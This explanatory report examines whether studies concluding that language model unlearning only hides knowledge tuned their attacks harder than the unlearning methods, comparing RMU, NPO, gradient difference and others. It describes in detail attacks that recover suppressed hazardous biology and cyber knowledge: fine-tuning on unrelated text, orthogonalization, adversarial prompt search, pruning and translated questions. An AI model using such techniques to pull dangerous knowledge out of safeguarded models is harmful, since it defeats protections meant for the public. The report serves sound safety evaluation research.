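# Method choice and uneven tuning in studies that find language model unlearning only hides knowledge

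## What does it mean to say that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose a chosen part of what it has learned while keeping the rest. In a language model, this may be personal data, the text of a copyrighted novel, or technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The reasons are partly legal. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites European and Californian privacy laws that oblige companies to delete information on request, including information used to train a model.

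A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of documents. What the model has learned about virology or Harry Potter is spread across the weights, so a developer can't delete a fact the way they would delete a file. Training again from the beginning without the unwanted documents is certain to work, but for a large model it is far too expensive to do on request. Most practical methods therefore rely on fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further, on a small amount of text, towards a new objective.

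The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, use this division to define an ideal called "exact unlearning". Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining on the retain set alone. Liu, Liu and Stone add that this ideal is worthless by itself, since a procedure that always returns the same useless model satisfies it. Every unlearning method therefore has a second goal, utility, which is performance on everything the model was not meant to forget.

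Researchers measure both targets with exams. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what a maker of biological, chemical or cyber weapons would need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To measure utility, they used MMLU, a general exam that covers 57 subjects. They then applied their own unlearning method, RMU, to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model also did much worse on introductory virology, which it was not meant to forget, but judging by the biology and overall MMLU scores, the method looks like a success.

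### Removal and suppression

A score near chance shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but not why. The knowledge may have been removed, meaning that nobody can recover it from the weights. Or it may have been suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but something stops the model from showing it. Some papers call suppression "obfuscation".

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this only suppresses the knowledge, which stays in the model. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal and bring out the answer. Unlearning was supposed to be better because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model no longer has.

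*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) illustrates the difference between hiding and removing knowledge with the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. A model that has stopped saying "1948" may still have weights that would be different if the right answer were 1949. Removal, as the paper formally defines it, means that the weights no longer depend on the right answer.

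Nobody can find leftover knowledge by inspecting billions of weights, so researchers attack the model to try to recover it. In the most common kind of attack, called a relearning attack, they train the unlearned model briefly and check whether the forgotten knowledge returns. If it returns after training on text that doesn't contain it, the weights must have held it already. A failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a different attack might have recovered it.

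Tests of whether RMU hides knowledge or removes it have disagreed. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's internal state, and the probes did barely better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. Yet they also conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it alters only three of the model's layers. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They regarded such fine-tuning attacks as outside RMU's purpose, because they had designed it for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can unlearn just before release. The recovery doesn't show that RMU had only hidden the knowledge, because they fine-tuned on the text that the model was supposed to have forgotten,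 which could have taught it the material again.

Later work tried to close this gap by keeping the answers out of the attacker's training data. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that several different attacks, including fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples, brought back much or most of the hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger let the attacker train on some of the forgotten facts and tested the model on others that cannot be guessed from them. For facts learned in the model's original training, they recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. This report uses "negative studies" for studies that attack unlearned models and conclude that the knowledge was suppressed.

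### Three unlearning methods and the settings they need

Three methods recur in this literature. Each consists of a loss, which is a quantity that training reduces, and a few settings that the researcher chooses. In ordinary training, the loss is the prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so it is small when the model predicts well.

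The crudest way to unlearn is to run this process backwards on the forget set, so that the prediction loss goes up. This is gradient ascent, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still counts it among the most widely adopted methods. Gradient difference adds a term that protects the rest of the model:

loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

Both losses on the right are prediction losses, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. α sets how much the retain set counts, and when α is zero the method is plain gradient ascent. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses λ instead of α and treats gradient difference as the field's foundational baseline.

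An invented example shows what α does. Suppose training could end at any of four versions of a model, with the losses below. Training favours the version with the lowest total loss.

| Version of the model | Forget loss | Retain loss | Total, α = 0.5 | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Lightly unlearned | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.45 | 0.2 | **3.5** |
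| Strongly unlearned | 5.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 | **−1.0** | 5.0 |
| Severely unlearned | 9.0 | 6.0 | **−6.0** | 3.0 | 21.0 |

A loss of 1 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%. With α at 0.5, training moves toward the severely unlearned version, which gives a probability of about 0.01% on forget text but only roughly 0.2% on retain text, making it useless. With α at 5, the probability on retain text barely drops, to 33%, but the probability on forget text is still 14%. The middle setting gives 0.7% on forget text and 14% on retain text. Above α = 10, the untouched model has the lowest total loss, so the model forgets nothing.

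Gradient difference would seem to barely work if tested only at α = 5, and to wreck models if tested only at α = 0.5. Researchers deal with this by limiting how much utility a model may lose. For instance, Deeb and Roger's main results cover unlearned models whose accuracy on retain questions fell by no more than 5% of the original figure. But even at the best α, the table describes only the model's predictions, and two models with the same forget loss could differ completely in what an attacker can get out of them.

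Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a fix for gradient ascent, whose loss has no lower bound. Gradient ascent pushes a token's probability down just as hard when it is already close to zero, which damages the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which utility quickly drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. They saw it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. When the task was to forget two of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to success at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically, so the method's results depend on when training stops.

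For NPO, write p for the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave it. Then

forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its effect is easiest to see in the size of each training push, which equals the push of gradient ascent multiplied by

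2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin with the same update. Once p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, the multiplier with β = 1 is about 0.02, and training barely changes this answer any further. With β = 0.1 it is still about 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO behaves more and more like gradient ascent, including its collapse. Zhang and colleagues also proved, for a much simpler kind of model than a language model, that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

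NPO usually comes with a retain term, which is the prediction loss on the retain set multiplied by a weight. This weight plays the same role as α above, but its effect is less simple than in the invented example. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5 on the task of forgetting 20 of the 200 authors, utility rose throughout, while forgetting improved up to a weight of about 2 and then got worse. They guess that the retain term helps the model keep writing sensible sentences with the wrong names in them, which is how a model never trained on those authors would answer.

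When they moved on to forgetting 100 of the authors, the weight decided the result. Their measure of forgetting is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without those authors; above 0.05, they count the forgetting as meaningful. Plain NPO with a retain term scored about 0.001. With the retain weight at 5 it passed. It was the same method on the same forget set, and a clear failure became a success because someone tuned one number. (The test compares the probabilities that the two models give to right and wrong answers, so a pass is no proof of removal.)

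Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, works on the inside of the model. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU picks a random direction u at the start, keeps it fixed, and trains on two terms:

forget loss = average squared distance between the activations on forget text and c × u

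retain loss = average squared distance between the activations on retain text and those of the original model on the same text

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here the forget loss is added rather than subtracted, because it measures the distance to a target. Training makes forget text produce large activations in a meaningless direction, while retain text keeps producing the same activations as before. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the method works because the activations on forget text are too large for later layers to use.

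RMU leaves the researcher with more to choose than the other two methods. Someone has to pick the layer at which to measure these distances, the layers whose weights may change, the coefficient c, the retain weight α and the number of training steps. Li and colleagues changed the weights of the chosen layer and of the two before it. For Zephyr-7B they settled on layer 7, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200. For Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, they took layer 15, with c at 300 and α at 350. The coefficient that suited one model was thus about 46 times the one that suited the other, which gives little hope that settings will carry over to a third. (Nor can one compare these values of α with those for gradient difference, since here α multiplies a squared distance between activations.)

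Other researchers have studied the choice itself. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) examines which value of the coefficient c works best for each layer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the updated layers and the coefficient separately. AdapRMU, a variant of RMU, sets c automatically from the size of the activations. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reviews AdapRMU alongside RMU as one of its main baselines.

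### How much a successful attack proves

"RMU" or "NPO" refers to a family of procedures, one for each combination of settings, and any particular unlearned model comes from just one of them. This greatly affects what a negative study can establish. The claim that unlearning only hides knowledge can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest reading is that a particular released model still holds the knowledge. One good attack is enough to prove it. Łucki and colleagues, who attacked a publicly released RMU version of Zephyr-7B, explicitly adopt this standard. They say unlearning has failed if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy, provided that the attack leaves the weights alone or trains only on data with little or no bearing on the forgotten knowledge. That seems to me the right standard for a safety question, since an attacker needs only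 one method that works.

A much stronger reading is that all the methods published so far only suppress knowledge. This generalizes from the models that were attacked to every published method, at every setting someone might have used. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mostly on one model with eight billion weights, but they write about "current unlearning methods". Whether their results support that phrase depends on whether they tested the best methods available, with settings that gave each a fair chance. The generalization would be false if even one published method, at one setting, withstood every serious attack.

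The strongest claim is that no unlearning method can remove knowledge. Taken literally, this is false, because retraining without the forget set removes the knowledge, and so does setting every weight to zero. The claim is only worth discussing for methods that preserve utility and need far less compute than retraining. Even for those methods, successful attacks could not prove it, because the next method might be an exception. Proving it would require an argument about how language models store what they learn. Neither Łucki and colleagues nor Deeb and Roger make this claim, and both limit their conclusions to current methods.

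There are four reasons to doubt that the evidence establishes the claim about published methods, let alone the claim about all possible ones. First, the methods attacked may have been weak, in which case better ones might not fail the same way. Second, the researchers may have searched at length for the best attack but hardly at all for the best defence. Wang and colleagues found that proper tuning can make some older unlearning methods outperform more advanced ones. Third, the main experiments in both studies used small models, with seven or eight billion weights, and larger models may store knowledge differently. Fourth, the forget sets were narrow. They were mostly exam questions about hazardous biology and collections of separate facts, which may be easier or harder to remove than other kinds of knowledge.

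## What did the main negative studies test, and how much did each side search?

Counts, mostly reported in appendices, partly show whether the attackers searched harder than the defenders. Deeb and Roger come first here because they described a fair comparison between the two sides before running one.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Their definition of removal uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the right answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning method. U has removed the answer if

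I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In the World Health Organization example, suppose a coin toss had set the founding year as either 1948 or 1949, and a model learned the year and then unlearned it. An inspector examines the model's weights after unlearning and guesses the year. If the mutual information between the weights and the year is zero, even a perfect inspector is right only half the time. If an inspector were right 90% of the time over many such tosses, the weights would contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the year, out of a possible one bit.

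The definition fits only answers that nobody can work out from general knowledge. Anyone who roughly knows what the WHO is can rule out most years without having learned when it was founded, so the test has to use options as close together as 1948 and 1949.

In practice, an attack plays the inspector. Deeb and Roger call the facts that the attacker may study T and the facts that the attacker must recover V, and the developer unlearns all of them together. The developer's goal is to

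minimise over U [ maximise over attacks ( average accuracy on V after the attack ) ]

where the average runs over different ways of splitting the facts. A method is therefore only as good as its result against the best attack that anyone can mount on it. How well it does before the attack doesn't enter the formula at all.

The attack, Retraining on T (RTT), trains the unlearned model on the facts in T and then tests it on V. If unlearning hid every fact in the same way, training that undoes this for T should undo it for V as well. The training can't teach the model V as long as the facts are independent. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man.

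They built three forget sets from facts that Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights, learned in its original training. The first contains questions about the years of major 20th-century events. For the second, they sorted the subjects of MMLU into ten groups with little in common, then used four groups as T and a fifth as V. The third is a filtered version of WMDP. They discarded questions that tested a skill or were too similar to another question, which left 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They unlearned from plain sentences stating the facts but attacked and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of phrasing it.

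Gradient difference and RMU substantially lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After RTT, accuracy on V returned nearly to its original level for all three methods. The headline figure of at least 88% is a recovery rate, calculated by dividing accuracy on V after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. Attacking the original model too makes the comparison fairer, because training on exam questions can raise the score even of a model that has not undergone unlearning.

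The recovery rate includes credit for correct guesses. If the attacked original scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. But a model with none of the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. Counting only the points above 25%, the recovery rate would be about 83% instead of 88%, which is still most of the knowledge.

RTT would give misleading results if it taught the model the answers or failed to recover knowledge the model still had. Deeb and Roger tested for both problems with made-up birthdays of made-up people. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after RTT, not far above guessing. To test whether RTT misses hidden knowledge, they built a model that was certain to have some. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only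 the second half, which left the stored birthdays in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the others, and RTT brought it back to 83%.

Both checks have limits. Llama 3 had already learned the real facts, so the researchers had no version of the model that had never learned them. For those facts, the claim that T can't teach V depends on how well the researchers chose the questions. They also acknowledge that RTT might fail against a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model.

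### Settings for the attack and settings for the defence

Deeb and Roger attacked each unlearned model with six learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights) and recorded accuracy after each of six epochs, or passes through T, which gave 36 versions of the attack per model. They did this with two choices of V and reported the version that did best on V. They had also compared four ways of computing the training loss and kept the one that recovered most. They used the same sweep over learning rates and epochs for all three methods and a larger one only for RepNoise, which was designed to resist fine-tuning. There too they matched what fine-tuning the original model achieved.

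Picking the best of 36 scores on the same questions used for the reported result inflates the attack's measured success. The reported margin of error is up to 5.5 points with 157 questions and two runs, so luck might add a few points to the recovered accuracy. But the original model, when attacked, should gain in the same way, and a few points can't explain a return to nearly the original accuracy.

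The defence search is harder to count because the paper doesn't give the number of settings tried. For each method, Deeb and Roger adjusted only the weight on the retain loss until accuracy was low on the forget questions and still high on the retain questions. Before the attack, they measured both accuracies and applied their 5% limit on lost utility.

This departs from their own formula, in which only accuracy after the attack counts. Suppose one setting of a method lowers the forget score to 26%, but the strongest attack raises it to 70%. Another setting lowers the score only to 31%, but the strongest attack raises it only to 45%. A developer following the formula would pick the second setting, but one who looked at scores before the attack would pick the first, and a negative study of that model would then report that the method hides almost all of the knowledge.

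Gaps in the two searches also bias the results in opposite directions. If the researchers missed a stronger attack, the recovered accuracy is too low and unlearning looks better than it is, while if they missed a better unlearning setting, the accuracy is too high and unlearning looks worse.

How much this matters depends on whether settings like the second one exist. Deeb and Roger found no sign of them when they unlearned more aggressively, at a greater cost in utility, because accuracy often came back there too. They also ran RTT on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger didn't choose that model's settings, but Li and colleagues hadn't chosen them to withstand fine-tuning either.

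### Many attacks on a few models

Łucki and colleagues ran several kinds of attack on the same released RMU model, whereas Deeb and Roger ran one kind at many settings. They also attacked two versions of Zephyr-7B that they had trained themselves. They trained one using NPO with a retain term, because plain NPO had wrecked the model in pilot runs. They trained the other to refuse questions on the forgotten topics, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard technique for training chatbots to prefer one kind of answer over another. The refusing model was a baseline, since unlearning that does more than hide knowledge should be much harder to undo than refusal training.

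They used five kinds of attack:

- Fine-tuning trains the model briefly on a few examples.
- Orthogonalization finds the direction in which unlearning has pushed the activations of each layer, and cancels it.
- The logit lens reads off an answer from the middle layers instead of waiting for the last one.
- Enhanced GCG is an automated search for a string of text that brings back the right answers when placed before a question.
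- Pruning sets a small share of the weights to zero, 0.9% of them for RMU and 2.0% for NPO.

The original Zephyr-7B scores 64.4% on the biology questions of WMDP. The other models scored as follows.

| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Orthogonalization | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
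| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Orthogonalization restored all the accuracy the model had lost to RMU. The attacked model scored 0.3 points above the original, but with 1,273 questions that difference is noise. Every attack except the logit lens recovered more from RMU than from the refusing model, so on this evidence RMU is easier to undo than the ordinary safety training it was supposed to improve on.

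The 62.4% in the RMU column came from training on five examples from the forget set, so the attacker used a little of the material the model was supposed to lose. A separate run used ten examples from the retain set and reached 61.6%. This is stronger evidence of suppression, because ten passages of ordinary biology can hardly contain the answers to an exam on hazardous biology.

Orthogonalization reached 64.7% when it used the original model's activations to identify what unlearning had changed. Without the original model, it reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the text that Łucki and colleagues used for comparison. The original model seems unlikely to have supplied the exam answers, because the attack takes only one direction per layer from it, the same for every question. Łucki and colleagues also found that cancelling the direction in the three layers that RMU had altered was enough.

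NPO resisted the attacks better. The best attack in the table recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and Łucki and colleagues write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning". But with a little more search, they recovered more than the table shows. Ten examples from the retain set brought NPO to 52.7%, and a thousand restored its full original accuracy. A variant of orthogonalization in the appendix also reached 49.4% on NPO, instead of 45.1%.

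The comparison between NPO and RMU was uneven. NPO lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by one point. NPO's drop is about 10% of the original score, twice the loss Deeb and Roger allowed on their own retain questions in their main results. The attackers also adapted enhanced GCG to the way RMU disrupts particular layers, but made no comparable changes for NPO. Some of NPO's apparent strength may therefore come from heavier damage to the model and a less carefully fitted attack.

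Łucki and colleagues chose NPO's settings through what they call a "limited" search over the learning rate, β, the number of epochs, the mixture of training data and the retain weight. They don't say how many combinations they tried. They chose a retain weight of 0.5, a tenth of what Zhang and colleagues used to make a model forget 100 authors, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show that 0.5 was a poor choice.

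They did not tune their fine-tuning attack far harder than this. They list a single set of training settings for it and varied only the data, using three sources and six sample sizes from 5 examples to 1,000. They put a lot of effort into studying how RMU works and designing adaptive attacks around its weaknesses, but that effort can't be expressed as a number of settings.

### Trivia, translations and ordinary web text

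Some evidence of hidden knowledge comes from far simpler tests. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on passages in which generic words replaced the characters and spells. They regarded testing such a model as an adversarial task, like jailbreaking, and released it so others could try to extract the knowledge.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the offer in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The model's inventors had measured success by "familiarity", a score GPT-4 gives for how much the model's continuation of a passage draws on the Harry Potter world. The unlearned model's familiarity score was 77% below the original's, and it stayed below the original's when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. But this measure favors the method, because the method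 trained the model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary. On trivia questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when giving short answers and nearly as well when choosing between two options.

Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the whole series, brought familiarity close to the original level. That is weak evidence of suppression, since the sentences could have taught the model the books again. The trivia result is stronger evidence because it involved no training. It suggests that the model had still been showing much of what it knew, and that the inventors' tests had missed it.

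Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also relied mainly on prompts. They used RMU and LLMU to remove either WMDP material or a large collection of Wikipedia articles on biology from Zephyr-7B and the chat version of Llama 3. LLMU is a relative of gradient difference, with a retain term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. They then reworded the exam questions, translated them, or put example questions from other subjects before them.

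Their largest percentage increases start from scores far below guessing, because the scoring counted a failure to answer as a wrong answer. On WMDP biology, translation into Hindi raised the score of the LLMU version of Llama 3 from 3.0% to 37.4%, an increase of more than 1,100%. Before any attack, this model was right on 59.4% of the questions it did answer, so much of the rise comes from the model answering again. The largest increase they report, 1,750% on cybersecurity questions, ends at 17.8%, still below guessing. The 37.4% on biology is also far below the original model's 71.0%, so the prompts alone recovered only part of the knowledge.

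Fine-tuning on ordinary web text recovered practically all of the lost accuracy. After 1,000 training steps, the two unlearned versions of Llama 3 scored 72.7% and 72.0% on WMDP biology, slightly above the original model. The two versions of Zephyr scored 66.2% and 65.7%, compared with 66.3% for the original. Because general web text is about as unrelated to the forget set as training data can be, this is some of the clearest evidence in any of the studies that the weights still held the knowledge.

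Doshi and Stickland also report doing roughly ten training runs to find good unlearning settings for each combination of dataset, method and model, except for RMU on Zephyr and WMDP, where they used the released version. They checked each run at regular intervals and stopped searching once they had a model that scored below 20% on the forget questions, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on a test of conversation. They were therefore looking for an acceptable model rather than the best one. One model they accepted was an LLMU version of Llama 3 whose MMLU score had dropped from 65.1% to 51.2%. As in the other studies, they did not consider accuracy after the attack when choosing models. They also warn that results varied a lot between checkpoints of the same run, so a denser search might have found different models.

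### The two searches side by side

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tests seven unlearning methods with relearning attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests eight methods against eleven attacks.

Counts of settings are only roughly comparable. The 36 versions of RTT came from six training runs per split, each with six epochs to choose from. If checkpoints are counted the same way, the ten or so RMU runs by Doshi and Stickland, which saved one every 50 steps, produced up to 200 candidate models, so in this case the defence arguably had more to choose from. None of the attackers' figures include whatever search a released model's inventors did.

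Doshi and Stickland quantify their search for unlearning settings. Deeb and Roger, Łucki et al. and Che et al. list the fine-tuning settings they used for their attacks but don't quantify any search for unlearning settings. A sceptical reader therefore can't rule out that they neglected this search, though the omission doesn't prove that they did.

In the table, "not reported" means that the study gives no number, while a dash makes no claim either way.

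| Study | Methods attacked | Who trained the unlearned models | Model and size | Forget domain | Settings tried for the defence | Settings tried for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues | Fine-tuning on generic rewrites | The method's inventors | Llama 2 Chat, 7B | Harry Potter | None: one released model | Eight tests, with fine-tuning on two amounts of text |
| *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* | Seven, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU | — | — | Fictitious authors, Harry Potter, WMDP | — | — |
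| Łucki and colleagues | RMU, NPO | RMU: its inventors; NPO: the attackers | Zephyr, 7B | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | RMU: none, one released model; NPO: "limited" search, number not reported | Five kinds of attack; fine-tuning with one set of training settings, three data sources and six sample sizes |
| Deeb and Roger | Gradient difference, RMU, training on wrong answers; also RepNoise | The attackers; also released RMU and RepNoise models | Mainly Llama 3, 8B | Years of events, MMLU subjects, WMDP, made-up birthdays | Not reported | Six learning rates and six epochs, on two splits; more for RepNoise |
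| Doshi and Stickland | LLMU, RMU | The attackers, except one released RMU model | Zephyr, 7B; Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | Wikipedia biology, WMDP biology and cybersecurity | About ten runs per dataset, method and model | Example questions, rewordings and translations; fine-tuning on one source of web text |
| Che and colleagues | Eight, including gradient difference and RMU | The attackers; also one released model | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | WMDP biology | Tuned, number not reported | Eleven attacks, with nine fine-tuning configurations |

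## Does the verdict hold for the strongest general unlearning methods?

Most of the early negative studies attacked three methods or fewer, and some of these were simple baselines, such as gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Even so, at least one later survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), applies the results to the whole field. It calls the work of Łucki and colleagues the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of state-of-the-art methods and reports their conclusion as applying to "existing unlearning methods", although they attacked only two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO.

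If the objection that the attacked methods were weak is right, a model unlearned with a stronger method should regain much less knowledge under the same attacks.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3, with eight billion weights, to forget hazardous biology. They did this with eight methods and saved eight checkpoints at even intervals during each training run. With one more model, which the inventors of a method called TAR had released, they had 65 unlearned models. Gradient difference, RMU and RepNoise (which pushes the activations on forget text towards random noise) had already appeared in the earlier studies. The other five work as follows:

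- RMU+LAT is RMU with an adversary that disturbs the model's activations during training, so that the forgetting has to survive the disturbance.
- ELM, short for "erasure of language memory", trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject.
- Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations on forbidden topics until they are at right angles to the original ones.
- PB&J looks for projections of the activations that do the most harm on the forget set and the least elsewhere.
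- TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

Five of the eleven attacks work through the prompt. Of the other six, two disturb the model's activations, one prunes its weights, and three fine-tune it. Each attack had to work for every question at once, so it is unlikely that any succeeded by forcing particular answers out of the model.

To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues defined an unlearning score:

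unlearning score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in utility) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Utility is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice exams, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and so picks up loss of fluency, counts for half. The original model's overall score is 0, and a score of 1 means the model is reduced to guessing on the biology questions and has lost nothing else.

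For RMU, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44. Its utility fell from about 0.65 to 0.59, a drop of 0.06. The score is therefore (0.44 − 0.06) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.84.

The table shows each method's checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. Each attack column gives accuracy after the most effective attack of that kind.

| Model | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Unlearning score |
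|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 41% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 37% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 42% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 39% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
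| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 32% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 31% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Six methods kept most of the model's utility, but all six models regained points under the best tampering attack, from 31 for RMU to 47 for ELM. ELM ended a point above the unattacked original. The prediction fails badly here, since RR and ELM look almost perfect before the attack, which then reverses nearly all of their unlearning.

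Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 training steps or fewer, but of the nine configurations they list, one ran for 25 steps and three ran for 50. But the result hardly depends on these longer runs, because a single update on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As with the retain-set attack by Łucki and colleagues, such text can hardly have supplied the answers, so the weights of those six models must still have held much of the knowledge.

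RMU held up best among the six methods. Guessing gives 25%, so the original model was 45 points above chance. The attacked RMU model, at 57%, was 32 points above chance, or about 71% of the original's margin. The attack restored nearly all of those 32 points, since the unlearned model had been only one point above chance. (Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which doesn't subtract the chance score, would be 57/71, or 80%.) The missing 13 points may be knowledge that RMU removed, knowledge that the attacks failed to reach, or general damage to the model. Doshi and Stickland's results favour the second explanation, since longer training on web text returned their own RMU version of the same model to its original accuracy, though they used other settings.

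The prompt attacks did far worse than the tampering attacks. They raised RR's score by two points and no method's by more than 14. Someone who tested RR only with prompts could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Resistance to prompts has some value when a model stays on a company's servers and outsiders can only send it prompts. But these results probably overstate that resistance, because the attacks were general-purpose. The prompt search that Łucki and colleagues adapted to RMU raised a different RMU model's score by 24 points, while the best prompt attack here raised RMU's by eight.

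TAR is the exception to the main result. Its best checkpoint rose only from 28% to 36%. The paper's text mentions one fine-tuning attack that gained more than 10 points, which doesn't quite match its table, but the gain is small either way. However, TAR scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and Che and colleagues found that it often had trouble writing fluently, so they call its robustness "unremarkable". An evaluation based only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage, because TAR lost just 10 points there.

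Damage to fluency alone may not explain why TAR resisted the attacks, since gradient difference harmed fluency just as much and fine-tuning still brought its biology score back to 67%. TAR may have removed some knowledge along with the fluency, or it may have hidden the knowledge where these attacks didn't reach. Which of these happened matters little for the claim at issue, because that claim concerns methods that preserve utility, and by this test TAR isn't one.

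### What counts as the strongest method

The ranking above uses only scores from before the attacks, so it does not reward a method for withstanding them. Putting the accuracy after the best attack into the same formula, which Che and colleagues do not do, places RMU first with 0.16, followed by PB&J with 0.12, RR with 0.07 and RMU+LAT with 0.02. RepNoise drops to −0.02, ELM and TAR to −0.09, and gradient difference to −0.77. A negative score means that the method reduced the model's utility by more than it reduced the knowledge an attacker could recover.

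The order changes a good deal. ELM falls from second place to a tie for second-last, and RMU, which has the oldest design of the four leading methods, rises from fourth to first. Gaps of a few hundredths mean little, because the published figures are rounded and most of these scores are close to zero. It matters more that no method scores anywhere near 1. If RMU is the strongest method by this standard, the early studies had already attacked the strongest method, and the complaint that they chose weak ones is much weaker.

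The same problem affects the choice of checkpoints. Che and colleagues report full results for only one checkpoint per method, the one with the highest score before the attack, so a checkpoint that forgot slightly less but resisted attack much longer would not appear in the table. For all 65 models, they give only scatter plots and a few counts. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. These counts compare attacks with one another, so they don't show how much of its knowledge any particular model regained.

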